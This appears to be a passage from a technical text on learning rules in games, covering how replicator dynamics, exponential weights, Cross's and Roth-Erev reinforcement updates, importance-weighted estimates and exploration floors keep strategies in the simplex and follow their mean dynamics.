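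The sum condition holds here only on the simplex, so rounding on a computer can break it. If rounding makes the total $1 + e$, the error obeys $\dot{e} = -(x^{\mathsf T} p)\,e$. It decays when the average payoff is positive and grows when the average is negative. At an average payoff of −10, a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ grows to 0.01 in about 3.2 units of time. Rescaling the strategy to sum to 1 after every step prevents this.

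Smooth fictitious play and the target form of projected gradient play both have the form $\dot{x} = y - x$, where the target $y$ is in the simplex. The entries of $y$ and of $x$ each sum to 1, so the velocities sum to zero. When $x_\kappa = 0$, its velocity is $y_\kappa$, which cannot be negative. Softmax and projection are Lipschitz, so the theorem applies.

Rules that store scores and play $x = \sigma(s)$ need no check. Softmax divides positive numbers by their sum, so any finite scores whatever give a strategy in the interior of the simplex. The scores themselves can wander anywhere. (A computer can still round a tiny probability to zero, which happens in standard double precision once a score is about 746 below the highest. The score survives the rounding, however, and the action can recover.)

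If a player's strategy moves along its payoff vector minus the mean of the vector's entries, the velocities sum to zero, but the rule fails the boundary condition. For example, from $x = (0.1, 0.9)$ with constant payoffs $p = (0, 1)$, the mean is 0.5 and the velocity is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, so $x_1 = 0.1 - 0.5t$. The strategy reaches the corner at time 0.2 and then leaves the simplex. At time 0.3 it is $(-0.05, 1.05)$.

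Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that this formula is correct for direct projection in the interior. At the boundary, their definition replaces the payoff vector with the nearest velocity in the tangent cone, which in the example is $(0, 0)$. With three actions, the correction also affects the actions still in use. If $p = (0, 1, 2)$ and action 1 has probability zero, the uncorrected velocity is $(-1, 0, 1)$ and the corrected one is $(0, -0.5, 0.5)$. Action 2 now loses probability because its payoff is below the average for actions 2 and 3. The velocity therefore jumps when a path reaches the boundary, so the Lipschitz theorem does not cover direct projection. Solutions still exist and are unique forwards in time by a separate theory of discontinuous equations.

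### When a finite step overshoots

Software runs these rules in discrete steps, and a velocity that is valid at every point can still give an invalid step. The simplest scheme is Euler's, which follows the current velocity for a time $h$:

$$x^+ = x + h f(x, p).$$

For replicator dynamics at $x = (0.1, 0.9)$ with payoffs $p = (-10, 10)$, the average payoff is 8, so the velocity of $x_1$ is $0.1 \cdot (-10 - 8) = -1.8$. An Euler step of size $h = 0.1$ gives $(-0.08, 1.08)$, which is not a probability distribution. With the same payoffs, the exact flow reaches about $(0.015, 0.985)$ in the same time. If the payoffs don't change, the next Euler step brings $x_1$ back to 0.093, so a check run only every second step would miss the negative value.

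The largest safe step follows from writing the update as

$$x_\kappa^+ = x_\kappa \big[\, 1 + h\,(p_\kappa - x^{\mathsf T} p) \,\big].$$

The bracket must not be negative for any action in use, and the worst-paid of these gives the tightest limit:

$$h \le \frac{1}{x^{\mathsf T} p - \min_\kappa p_\kappa},$$

with the minimum over actions in use. In the example this is $1/18 \approx 0.056$. If all payoffs lie in an interval of width $R$, then $x^{\mathsf T} p - p_\kappa$ is at most $(1 - x_\kappa)R$, so $h \le 1/R$ is safe from every starting point and keeps positive probabilities positive. This gives $1/20$ in the example and $1/2$ in matching pennies.

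A player that sees only payoffs may not know $R$ in advance. It can instead recalculate the first bound from each payoff vector, but the step size then varies with the payoffs. Neither bound guarantees accuracy. At $h = 0.05$, the Euler step gives $x_1 = 0.01$, whereas the exact flow over that time gives 0.039.

Rules that move the strategy $x$ toward a target $y$ are much easier to keep in the simplex. Their Euler step, $(1-h)x + hy$, is a weighted average of two points in the simplex, so it is valid for every step size $h$ between 0 and 1 at any scale of payoffs.

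Exponential weights avoids the bound altogether. The player multiplies each probability by a positive factor and rescales:

$$x_\kappa^+ = \frac{x_\kappa\, e^{h p_\kappa}}{\sum_j x_j\, e^{h p_j}}.$$

This is the multiplicative-weights rule, and it reproduces the replicator flow exactly if the payoffs stay constant during the step. A third remedy is to take the Euler step and project the result onto the simplex. The table shows the results of applying each method for 0.1 units of time at $p = (-10, 10)$, then for another 0.1 with the payoffs reversed to $(10, -10)$. It also includes a projected gradient step, $x^+ = \Pi[x + hp]$, which belongs to a different rule.

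| Method, starting from $x_1 = 0.1$ | $x_1$ after the first 0.1 | $x_1$ after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replicator flow | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| One Euler step | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Ten Euler steps of 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Exponential weights, one step | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| Euler step, then projection | 0 | 0 |
| Euler step, then projection with a floor of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Projected gradient step | 0 | 1 |

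Smaller steps leave the rule unchanged but need more computation and more observations of the payoffs. Projection after a replicator step is the worst choice here because it permanently removes action 1, which the flow would have left with a probability of 1.5%. Under the gradient rule, the same projection does not remove an action permanently, because the action's probability can rise again from zero.

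Exponential weights and the projected gradient step both choose the strategy $y$ that maximises the gain $h\,p^{\mathsf T}y$ minus a penalty for moving away from $x$. For exponential weights the penalty is $\sum_\kappa y_\kappa \ln(y_\kappa / x_\kappa)$, and for the gradient step it is half the squared distance between $y$ and $x$. The logarithmic penalty becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, so no finite payoff difference can eliminate an action. The squared distance stays finitely steep, so the gradient step can set a probability to zero. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm derive the continuous-time versions of both rules from the same trade-off between gain and penalty.

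An update can stay in the simplex and still depart from the continuous flow, however. Exponential weights holds payoffs fixed during each step, but in a game they change as the players move. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, study a family of congestion games, in which an action's payoff falls as more players use it. Replicator dynamics always converge in these games. Exponential weights almost inevitably becomes chaotic as the step size grows, although every strategy it produces is a valid distribution. A scheme in which players imitate others in proportion to payoff differences can converge, become unstable or turn chaotic at large steps, depending on the equilibrium. A biological model of competition within a species converges at every parameter value. All three reduce to replicator dynamics in the limit of small steps, so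 the choice of discretisation can determine the long-run outcome.

### Updates from a realised payoff

A player that sees only its realised payoff $r$ for the action $a$ it took can use the update

$$x^+ = x + d\,r\,(e_a - x) = (1 - d r)\,x + d r\, e_a,$$

where $d > 0$ is the step size and $e_a$ is the pure strategy that plays $a$ for certain. The right-hand side is a convex combination, meaning a weighted average with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, whenever $0 \le d r \le 1$. The new strategy then lies on the line segment between $x$ and the corner $e_a$. If payoffs are nonnegative and never exceed $r_{\max}$, any $d \le 1/r_{\max}$ is safe.

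A negative payoff pushes the strategy away from the corner, and it can push too far. Suppose the row player in matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.1, happens to show heads and loses 1. With $d = 0.2$, its new probability of heads is $0.1 - 0.2 \cdot 0.9 = -0.08$. Had it shown tails and lost, the same step would have moved it harmlessly to 0.12. In general, a loss of size $|r|$ on action $a$ requires

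$$d\,|r| \le \frac{x_a}{1 - x_a}.$$

This limit shrinks to zero with $x_a$, so no fixed step size is safe throughout the interior.

Toonsi and Shamma therefore assume that all payoffs are positive. A player can arrange this by adding a constant to its payoffs, which leaves its best responses unchanged. In matching pennies, adding 2 turns the payoffs into 3 and 1, and any $d$ up to $1/3$ then keeps the strategy valid. To choose the constant, the player must know a lower bound on its payoffs, and an overly cautious bound makes the constant larger than necessary. The constant cancels out of the expected motion but not out of the individual steps, so with a larger constant the player must use a smaller $d$ or accept larger random jumps.

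Toonsi and Shamma's version with added memory needs a tighter limit, because it corrects each payoff with a term that depends on estimates $r / \sigma_a$, where $r$ is the payoff and $\sigma_a$ is the probability of the action taken. A payoff of 3 on an action taken 1% of the time produces an estimate of 300. They bound the estimates by keeping every $\sigma_a$ above a floor $\varepsilon$, and prove that $x$ then stays in the simplex if $d is small enough and the added memory is itself stable.

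### Faces that replicator dynamics cannot leave

The replicator equation makes $p_\kappa - x^{\mathsf T}p$ the growth rate of $x_\kappa$, so

$$x_\kappa(t) = x_\kappa(0)\, \exp\!\left( \int_0^t \big( p_\kappa - x^{\mathsf T} p \big)\, d\tau \right).$$

The exponential is positive and finite at every finite time, so the set of actions with positive probability never changes. Sandholm proves this for all imitative dynamics, in which agents switch only to actions they see others using.

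Every face of the simplex is invariant. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts with no probability on scissors stays on the edge between rock and paper, however high the payoff to scissors would be. Starting in the interior avoids this, but starting very close to a face still delays learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, a replicator player who begins with a one-in-a-million probability of defecting needs between 7 and 14 units of time to reach one half, depending on the opponent.

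A floor removes the trap. The player restricts itself to strategies that give every action at least probability $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ at most one over the number of actions. It also keeps the player exploring, which matters when it sees only realised payoffs. Toonsi and Shamma apply the floor to the strategy $\sigma = \Pi_\varepsilon[x]$ from which the player draws its action, where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ projects onto the restricted set, and leave $x$ itself free to approach the boundary. The expected motion becomes

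$$\dot{x}_\kappa = \sigma_\kappa P_\kappa - (\sigma^{\mathsf T} P)\, x_\kappa,$$

where $P$ is the player's payoff vector. At $x_\kappa = 0$ the velocity is $\sigma_\kappa P_\kappa$, which is positive because the payoffs are, so an abandoned action returns. With negative payoffs the same term would violate the boundary condition.

The floor leaves the dynamics unchanged near a completely mixed equilibrium if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. But it rules out pure strategies. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a player facing a defector in the prisoner's dilemma earns at most 0.99 instead of 1.

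Another option is a rule that revives good actions without a floor. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, use Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, an older rule from evolutionary game theory:

$$\dot{x}_\kappa = [p_\kappa - x^{\mathsf T}p]_+ - x_\kappa \sum_j [p_j - x^{\mathsf T}p]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The velocities sum to zero, and an unused action has a nonnegative velocity, so the rule satisfies both conditions. Two certain cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma each face payoffs $(3, 5)$ and earn 3, so the probability of defection starts to rise at the rate 2. The Euler step is valid if $h \sum_j [p_j - x^{\mathsf T}p]_+ \le 1$. At $x = (0.1, 0.9)$ and $p = (-10, 10)$ that allows steps up to 0.5, nine times the replicator limit, because the rule responds to how far good actions exceed the average and not to how far bad ones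 fall short.

### Coordinates without the redundant dimension

A strategy over $k$ actions has only $k - 1$ free numbers, since the last probability follows from the others. Toonsi and Shamma remove the redundancy by measuring deviations from a completely mixed equilibrium strategy $x^*$:

$$x = x^* + N w, \qquad \mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T} N = 0, \qquad N^{\mathsf T} N = I.$$

The matrix $N$ has $k$ rows and $k - 1$ columns. The columns are perpendicular unit vectors whose entries sum to zero. *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (2026) describes them as an orthonormal basis of the simplex's tangent space. For two actions, $N$ is the single column $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. For three, one choice of columns is $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}$.

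The new coordinates are $w = N^{\mathsf T}(x - x^*)$, and the length of $w$ is the distance from $x$ to $x^*$. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads with probability 0.7 has $w = 0.2\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$. The entries of $x$ sum to 1 for every $w$, but they can be negative when $w$ is large. In matching pennies, they are nonnegative only when $|w| \le 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$.

The same matrix simplifies the payoffs. Multiplying a payoff vector by $N^{\mathsf T}$ removes the part common to all actions, so the payoff vector at a completely mixed equilibrium, $\alpha\mathbf{1}$, becomes zero. Then multiplying by $N$ gives the original payoff vector with its mean subtracted from each entry, which is the velocity under direct projection in the interior.

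The original coordinates can mislead anyone who tests whether an equilibrium is stable. Under replicator dynamics, an error in the total grows at the rate $-\alpha$ near a completely mixed equilibrium with payoff $\alpha$. Subtracting 2 from every payoff in matching pennies makes this rate $+2$, and a calculation with all four probabilities would then report an instability that no valid strategy can follow. In the reduced coordinates this spurious direction disappears. With $w_1$ for the row player and $w_2$ for the column player, replicator dynamics in matching pennies become

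$$\dot{w}_1 = (1 - 2w_1^2)\, w_2, \qquad \dot{w}_2 = -(1 - 2w_2^2)\, w_1,$$

and adding a constant to either player's payoffs leaves these two equations unchanged.

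## Learning from realised payoffs alone

Replicator dynamics, projected gradient play and the other rules in open form take the whole payoff vector as input. A player that sees only its realised payoff can still follow these rules on average by replacing each unknown quantity with an unbiased random estimate and taking steps small enough for the errors to cancel.

### Cross's reinforcement update

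The simplest method never estimates the payoff vector. It is the realised-payoff update from the previous section, which moves the strategy towards the action just taken:

$$x^+ = x + d\,r\,(e_a - x).$$

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller developed learning models of this kind in the 1950s, and John Cross applied them to economic behaviour in 1973. With positive payoffs, every action, even the worst, gains probability whenever the player takes it, but better actions gain more each time and so come to be played more often.

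To find the expected motion, follow one action $\kappa$. Its probability rises by $d\,r\,(1 - x_\kappa)$ if the player takes it and falls by $d\,r\,x_\kappa$ if the player takes another. The players draw their actions independently, so the average payoff after action $j$ is the entry $P_j$ of the payoff vector. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[x_\kappa^+ - x_\kappa] = d \Big[ x_\kappa P_\kappa (1 - x_\kappa) - \sum_{j \ne \kappa} x_j P_j\, x_\kappa \Big] = d\, x_\kappa \big( P_\kappa - x^{\mathsf T} P \big),$$

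which is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size. The factor $x_\kappa$ appears because the player samples each action in proportion to its probability.

Suppose $x = (0.2, 0.8)$ and the two actions always give payoffs of 1 and 0.5, respectively. With probability 0.2 the player takes action 1, and $x_1$ rises by $0.8d$. With probability 0.8 the player takes action 2, and $x_1$ falls by $0.1d$. The expected change is $0.16d - 0.08d = 0.08d$, which matches the replicator formula, $0.2 \cdot (1 - 0.6)\,d$. The standard deviation of the change is $0.36d$, more than four times its mean. If the strategy barely changes, the total expected change equals the standard deviation of the total change after about 20 rounds.

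Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the whole random path approaches the replicator path in a continuous-time limit. In Garrido-Merchán's precise statement of the limit, the step size $d$ goes to zero, one unit of time contains $1/d$ rounds, and the two paths agree over any fixed, finite period. The theorem does not cover endless play with a fixed step size.

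### Importance-weighted estimates

Other rules need an actual payoff vector. The player can construct a substitute by dividing its payoff by the probability of the action it took and entering zero for all the other actions:

$$\tilde{P} = \frac{r}{x_a}\, e_a.$$

This is the importance-weighted estimate. Entry $\kappa$ is nonzero only when the player takes $\kappa$, which happens with probability $x_\kappa$, so

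$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{P}_\kappa] = x_\kappa \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[r \mid a = \kappa]}{x_\kappa} = P_\kappa.$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as every action has positive probability. In the example it equals $(5, 0)$ one fifth of the time and $(0, 0.625)$ otherwise, so its mean is $(1, 0.5)$.

The same calculation with squares gives the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tilde{P}_\kappa) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2 \mid a = \kappa]}{x_\kappa} - P_\kappa^2.$$

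The variance of the payoff estimate grows as one over the action's probability $x_\kappa$. For an action that always pays 1, the variance is 4 at $x_\kappa = 0.2$ and 99 at $x_\kappa = 0.01$. All of this noise comes from the player's own sampling, since the payoff is constant.

Substituting $\tilde{P}$ into an Euler step of replicator dynamics gives Cross's update exactly. The estimated average payoff $x^{\mathsf T}\tilde{P}$ is $r$, and $x_\kappa \tilde{P}_\kappa$ is $r$ for the action taken and zero for the others. The factor $x_\kappa$ cancels the division by a small probability in $\tilde{P}_\kappa$, so Cross's rule has mild noise even when some actions are rare. Projected gradient play lacks this factor, so playing a rare action can move its strategy far across the simplex.

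An unbiased estimate can also produce a badly biased rule. In smooth fictitious play at temperature 0.5, the target is the softmax of the payoffs divided by 0.5, which for payoffs $(1, 0.5)$ puts probability 0.73 on action 1. With the estimate in place of the payoffs, the target probability of action 1 is almost exactly 1 one fifth of the time and 0.22 otherwise. Its average is 0.38, so on average the target favours the worse action. This happens because softmax is not linear, so the mean of its outputs differs from its output at the mean. Rules that add the estimates to a running score, such as the standard bandit algorithm EXP3, avoid most of this problem because the errors average out in the score before softmax is applied.

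Some algorithms divide by $x_a + \gamma$ instead of $x_a$, where $\gamma$ is a small positive constant, which makes the estimate less noisy but slightly biased. For an action that pays 1 and has probability 0.01, choosing $\gamma = 0.01$ reduces the variance from 99 to about 25 but halves the average estimate. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm of this type, EXP3-IX, for one of its two methods for zero-sum games and an unbiased estimate for the other.

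### Running payoff estimates

A player can also average out the noise before using the payoffs. It stores an estimate $Q_\kappa$ of what each action pays and corrects the estimate for the action it takes:

$$Q_a^+ = Q_a + \mu\,(r - Q_a).$$

The other estimates stay unchanged. In a fixed environment, the estimates converge to the true average payoffs if the player takes every action infinitely often and the step size $\mu$ shrinks at a suitable rate. In a game, the opponents are learning too, so the estimates may lag behind the current average payoffs. With $\mu = 0.001$, an estimate reflects roughly the last 1,000 plays of its action. If the player takes that action 1% of the time, those plays span about 100,000 rounds, during which the opponents' strategies may have changed completely.

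Individual Q-learning corrects for this by dividing the step by the action's probability. Leslie and Collins, in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, analyse this rule, in which the player draws its action from a smoothed best response to its estimates. With softmax, the rule is

$$x = \sigma(Q/T), \qquad Q_a^+ = Q_a + \frac{\lambda}{x_a}\,(r - Q_a).$$

The expected change in $Q_\kappa$ is now $\lambda\,(P_\kappa - Q_\kappa)$ for every action, however rare. The mean dynamics are therefore $\dot{Q} = P - Q$, which is the discounted-scores rule with the estimates as scores. Every estimate discounts old payoffs at the same rate per round, but the estimates for rare actions rest on fewer observations. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the estimate for an action played 1% of the time covers about 1,000 rounds but only about ten plays of that action.

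Dividing $\lambda$ by $x_a$ can also make a step too large. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and $x_a = 0.02$, the step is 5, and a payoff of 1 moves an estimate from 0 to 5. Leslie (2004), in *Reinforcement learning in games*, suggests capping $\lambda$ at the smallest current action probability, so that an estimate never moves past the payoff just received.

Leslie and Collins prove that the strategies converge with probability 1 in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player partnership games, where both players receive the same payoff. They call the limit a Nash distribution. With softmax, it is the logit equilibrium of the discounted-scores rule, so it is generally not a Nash equilibrium. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (2017) reports that no convergence results yet existed for this kind of independent estimation with more than two players.

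### Different learning speeds

Keeping the estimates and the strategy separate lets the player update them at different speeds. Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, let the strategy move towards the smoothed best response with step size $\lambda_n$ while the estimates move with a larger step size $\mu_n$:

$$x^+ = (1 - \lambda_n)\,x + \lambda_n\,\sigma(Q/T), \qquad \frac{\lambda_n}{\mu_n} \to 0.$$

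The strategy eventually moves so slowly that the estimates can keep up. A theorem by Vivek Borkar then lets the analyst treat the estimates as exact. The strategies follow smooth fictitious play without the players needing to see one another's actions. Applying softmax to an average of many payoffs also removes the bias of the earlier softmax example. The same method would work for any rule that takes the payoff vector as input. In Leslie and Collins's version, the strategies converge to a Nash distribution with probability 1 in two-player zero-sum games and in partnership games with any number of players.

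The two speeds separate slowly. With $\lambda_n = 1/n$ and $\mu_n = n^{-0.7}$, the estimates move only about 8 times as fast as the strategy after 1,000 rounds, and about 63 times as fast after a million.

Leslie and Collins also let the players learn at different speeds. In Shapley's game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors, the strategies of players who learn at the same speed can cycle forever. Leslie simulated individual Q-learning in this game at temperature 0.1. When both players used steps of $(n + 100)^{-0.9}$, their strategies settled into a cycle. When one player's steps shrank faster, so that the ratio of its steps to the other player's went to zero, the strategies approached the game's only Nash distribution. The fast player has time to respond fully to each small change by the slow player, so the slow player effectively learns against an opponent whose strategy has already settled.

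The players need not agree on who learns fastest. Leslie points out that if each player draws the exponent of its step size at random from a continuous range, no two exponents will be equal, so the ratio of a slower player's step size to a faster player's will go to zero. But different speeds do not guarantee convergence in every game. The proof requires the faster players' strategies to converge whenever the slower players' strategies are held fixed, which always happens with two players but can fail with more.

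### Exploration floors and their bias

All these methods require the player to keep trying every action, which a floor $\varepsilon$ on the action probabilities ensures. If payoffs never exceed $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, the floor also limits the variance of the importance-weighted estimate to at most $r_{\max}^2/\varepsilon$.

The way a player imposes the floor determines where bias appears. With the projection that Toonsi and Shamma use, bias appears only near the boundary. Suppose a player uses Cross's update in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who always defects, with 1 added to all payoffs to make them positive. With a floor of 0.01, the expected change in the stored strategy is zero at a cooperation probability of about 0.005, but the player cooperates 1% of the time.

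The common alternative is to mix in a uniform choice by drawing from $y = (1 - k\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon \mathbf{1}$, where $k$ is the number of actions. This also introduces bias in the interior. At a completely mixed equilibrium where every action pays $\alpha$, the mean motion of Cross's update is $\alpha\,(y - x)$, which is zero only if $x$ is uniform. In the variant of matching pennies with a prize of 3, the column player's equilibrium probability of heads is one third. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $y = 1/3$ requires $x \approx 0.315$, and the update then pushes $x$ towards one half at a rate of about $0.019\,\alpha$.

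One player's exploration also changes the other players' payoffs. Suppose that in a two-player game, action A yields 1 if the opponent chooses A and −200 if the opponent chooses B, while B always yields 0. Then (A, A) is a strict equilibrium. But if the opponent explores by choosing each action with probability at least 0.01, the expected payoff of A is at most $0.99 - 2 = -1.01$, so B is the better action.

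In Q-learning, the temperature controls how much players explore. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) recounts a result by Stefanos Leonardos and Georgios Piliouras that changing the amount of exploration can make a stable equilibrium unstable or change the number of equilibria.

Letting the floor shrink removes the bias in the long run, but it must shrink slowly. The player tries every action infinitely often if the floors $\varepsilon_n$ add up to infinity. With importance-weighted estimates and step sizes $d_n$, the accumulated noise also stays bounded if the sum of $d_n^2/\varepsilon_n$ is finite. Steps of $1/n$ with a floor proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ meet both conditions. Fiegel and colleagues use a similar schedule for entire rounds. Both players explore with probabilities that go to zero but add up to infinity, and otherwise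 play their current best guess.

### When a random rule follows its mean dynamics

Stochastic approximation is the branch of probability theory that connects such noisy updates to differential equations. Its central technique, the ODE method, writes the update as

$$z_{n+1} = z_n + d_n \big[ F(z_n) + H_n \big],$$

where $z_n$ contains everything the players store, $F$ is the expected motion and $H_n$ is the noise. Toonsi and Shamma state the version they use, due to Michel Benaïm, with five conditions:

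- The step sizes have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite one. The process can then travel any distance while the total noise stays limited. Steps of $1/n$ qualify and constant steps do not.
- The stored quantities stay in a bounded, closed set. Strategies do so automatically, but payoff estimates and other memory need a separate proof.
- $F$ is Lipschitz on that set.
- The noise has mean zero given the current state, and its variance is bounded. A fixed floor ensures the second part for importance-weighted estimates.
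- The process can reach the equilibrium: at any time, it has a positive probability of later coming as close as one likes. A floor helps here too, because it prevents the process from getting stuck at a boundary.

If the equilibrium is locally asymptotically stable under $\dot{z} = F(z)$, meaning that nearby paths stay near it and converge to it, the learning process converges to it with positive probability. If all paths also converge to it, the probability is 1. Toonsi and Shamma use the theorem to extend rules with added memory to learning from realised payoffs.

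For a locally stable equilibrium, the theorem guarantees only a positive probability of convergence, which can be tiny. It also does not bound how long the process takes to get close. The learning process has the same problems as the differential equation, so if the mean dynamics circle around an equilibrium, decreasing step sizes do not make the strategies converge to it.

### How Cross's rule locks into a pure action

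Börgers and Sarin show that under Cross's rule with a constant step size, each player eventually settles on a single action with probability 1. This never happens under the rule's differential equation. In matching pennies, no pair of single actions is an equilibrium, so the players are certain to settle on actions that are not an equilibrium.

Leslie calculates how this happens. Suppose the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser 0, and let $p$ and $q$ be the players' probabilities of heads. The quantity $h = p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ is $1/16$ at the equilibrium and zero on the boundary. Replicator dynamics keep it constant, so their paths circle forever. Under Cross's rule, only the winner updates its strategy, and averaging over the four outcomes gives

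$$\mathbb{E}[h_{n+1} \mid p_n, q_n] = (1 - d^2)\,h_n.$$

The noise pushes the players outwards a little in every round. At $d = 0.01$, the expected value of $h$ halves about every 6,900 rounds. Time $t$ contains $t/d$ rounds, which together multiply the expected value of $h$ by about $e^{-dt}$. This is consistent with Börgers and Sarin's limit theorem, because the factor approaches 1 as $d$ goes to zero for any fixed $t$. If $d$ is fixed instead, the factor approaches zero as $t$ grows.

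Players cannot recover once their strategies reach the boundary. Leslie and Collins explain that the only randomness in the rule comes from the strategy itself, so the randomness fades as the strategy approaches a pure action. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that the strategy stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1.

Lock-in doesn't require an opponent. In the example with $x = (0.2, 0.8)$ and constant payoffs of 1 and 0.5, the replicator path always leads to action 1. But each time the player takes action 2, the probability of action 1 shrinks by the factor $1 - 0.5d$. The probability that the player never tries action 1 is the product of the chances of taking action 2 in every round, which is about 1.5% at $d = 0.1$ and 43% at $d = 0.5$. The total chance of lock-in is higher, because the player may try action 1 a few times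 and then abandon it. In games, players using Cross's rule can fail to learn even a strict equilibrium. Ianni (2011) considers learning to play one a basic requirement for a theory of learning and notes that Cross's rule doesn't meet it.

Decreasing step sizes help in matching pennies, where the expected value of $h$ stays above zero in the long run if the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. Leslie ran three sets of 100 simulations, each lasting 100,000 rounds, with step sizes $(n + 100)^{-\rho}$ for $\rho = 1$, $0.8$ and $0.6$. The runs tended to finish closer to the boundary when the steps decreased more slowly. The formula for $h$ gives the expected loss for these schedules, and the sum of the steps gives the elapsed time in the differential equation.

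| Step size in round $n$ | Time covered in 100,000 rounds | Expected share of $h$ remaining |
|---|---|---|
| $(n+100)^{-1}$ | 6.9 | 99% |
| $(n+100)^{-0.8}$ | 37 | 90% |
| $(n+100)^{-0.6}$ | 234 | 23% |
| 0.01 throughout | 1,000 | 0.005% |

One circuit near the equilibrium takes about 12.6 units of time, so the most cautious schedule completes only about half a circuit in 100,000 rounds. None of the schedules leads to the equilibrium, because the replicator paths they approximate do not converge to it.

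### Roth and Erev's rule

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed a reinforcement rule in the 1990s that chooses its own step size. The player keeps a positive number for each action, called its propensity, and picks actions in proportion to their propensities. It then adds the payoff it receives to the propensity of the action it took. If $S$ is the sum of the propensities, the strategy changes by

$$x^+ = x + \frac{r}{S + r}\,(e_a - x).$$

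This rule is Cross's update with a step that shrinks as payoffs accumulate. If the propensities start at 1 and 4 and the payoffs are 1 and 0.5, the expected increase in the probability of action 1 is about 0.012. If the propensities start at 100 and 400, the expected increase is 0.00016, almost exactly the replicator rate of 0.08 divided by the total propensity of 500.

The rule became popular because it described people's behaviour well. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, credit learning models of this type with considerable success in explaining behaviour in economic experiments. They also note that medical statisticians had arrived at the same rule independently. In one design for clinical trials, a ball drawn from an urn determines each patient's treatment, and after every success the doctors add another ball of the same type.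 Stephen Durham and colleagues proved in 1998 that the share of the most successful treatment approaches 1.

Hopkins and Posch assume that all payoffs and initial propensities are positive. They prove that the rule has zero probability of converging to a rest point of replicator dynamics that is not a Nash equilibrium. In two-player games, it also has zero probability of converging to a Nash equilibrium that is linearly unstable under replicator dynamics, meaning that some small deviations grow exponentially. In almost all two-player partnership games, the rule converges to a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1.

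Several earlier authors had published proofs of parts of this conclusion, but Hopkins and Posch found gaps in them. One standard theorem requires an equilibrium that attracts every starting point, which replicator dynamics never have, because a path that starts on a face stays there. Another, by Robin Pemantle, rules out convergence to unstable points if the noise pushes in every direction, but there is no noise at a pure strategy.

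A variant by Brian Arthur shows that these gaps matter. Arthur's rule rescales the propensities so that their sum in round $n$ is $Cn$, for some constant $C$. Consider a game in which one action pays 2 and the other pays 1, whatever the opponent does. Martin Posch proved that if $C < 1$, Arthur's rule converges with positive probability to a point where at least one player uses the worse action. This happens even though the step sizes shrink like $1/n$ and the replicator equation leads to the better action from every interior start.

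The two rules differ in how quickly they reduce the probability of other actions. Suppose a player takes the same action for $n$ consecutive rounds and receives $r$ each time. Under Arthur's rule, the probability of the other actions falls roughly as $n^{-r/C}$. If $r > C$, these probabilities have a finite sum, and the player may never try anything else again. Under Roth and Erev's rule, the propensities of the other actions stay fixed while the total propensity grows by $r$ each round, so their probability falls as $1/n$ for any payoff $r$. The sum of $1/n$ is infinite, so the player is certain to try another action eventually.

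The self-adjusting step also changes the mean dynamics, because a player who earns more accumulates propensity faster and so learns more slowly. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) derives replicator dynamics from a continuous version of the rule, up to a factor that differs between players. This factor can determine whether play converges. Alan Beggs proved that the rule converges to the equilibrium in two-action constant-sum games with a unique equilibrium, where Cross's rule with decreasing steps can settle into a cycle. Hopkins and Posch could not extend this result to games that are constant-sum only after rescaling, because rescaling one player's payoffs changes the relative learning speeds.

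### Choosing the step size, floor and estimator

The step size must be large enough for the strategy to move as far as needed in the available rounds, but small enough that noise doesn't determine the outcome. A replicator player that starts with probability 0.2 on an action worth 0.5 more than the alternative needs 8.7 units of time to reach 0.95. This takes about 870 rounds at a constant step of 0.01, but about 577,000 with steps of $1/(n + 100)$. If a strategy has hardly moved, the designer should add up the steps to find the elapsed time before concluding that it has converged.

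Steps of $10/(n + 1000)$ also start at 0.01 and need only about 1,400 rounds. But under Cross's rule, a long run of an action with a payoff above 0.1 would then reduce the probabilities of the alternatives so quickly that the player might never return to them, so this schedule needs a floor on each action's probability. The clearest sign that steps are too large is that repeated runs from the same starting point finish at different pure actions, although the mean dynamics lead to only one. If opponents keep changing, a constant step with a floor may be better than a decreasing one, which eventually becomes too small to follow them.

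A floor is too low if the player leaves some action untried for thousands of rounds, or if one payoff from a rare action visibly changes the strategy. To check whether it is too high, the designer can halve it and repeat the run. If the long-run strategy changes noticeably, the floor is influencing it.

The right estimator depends on the learning rule. Replicator dynamics need none, because Cross's update already has the correct mean. Rules that add up payoffs can use importance-weighted estimates directly. Rules that apply softmax or a projection to current payoffs need running averages. If their target jumps between corners from one round to the next, the player is probably using single-round estimates. Running averages can instead lag behind current payoffs. If an action's recent payoffs stay above or below its stored estimate for a long time, the estimate is adapting too slowly, and the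 player should either raise the estimate's step size or update the strategy more slowly.

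## Stability, cycling and regret when the rules play each other

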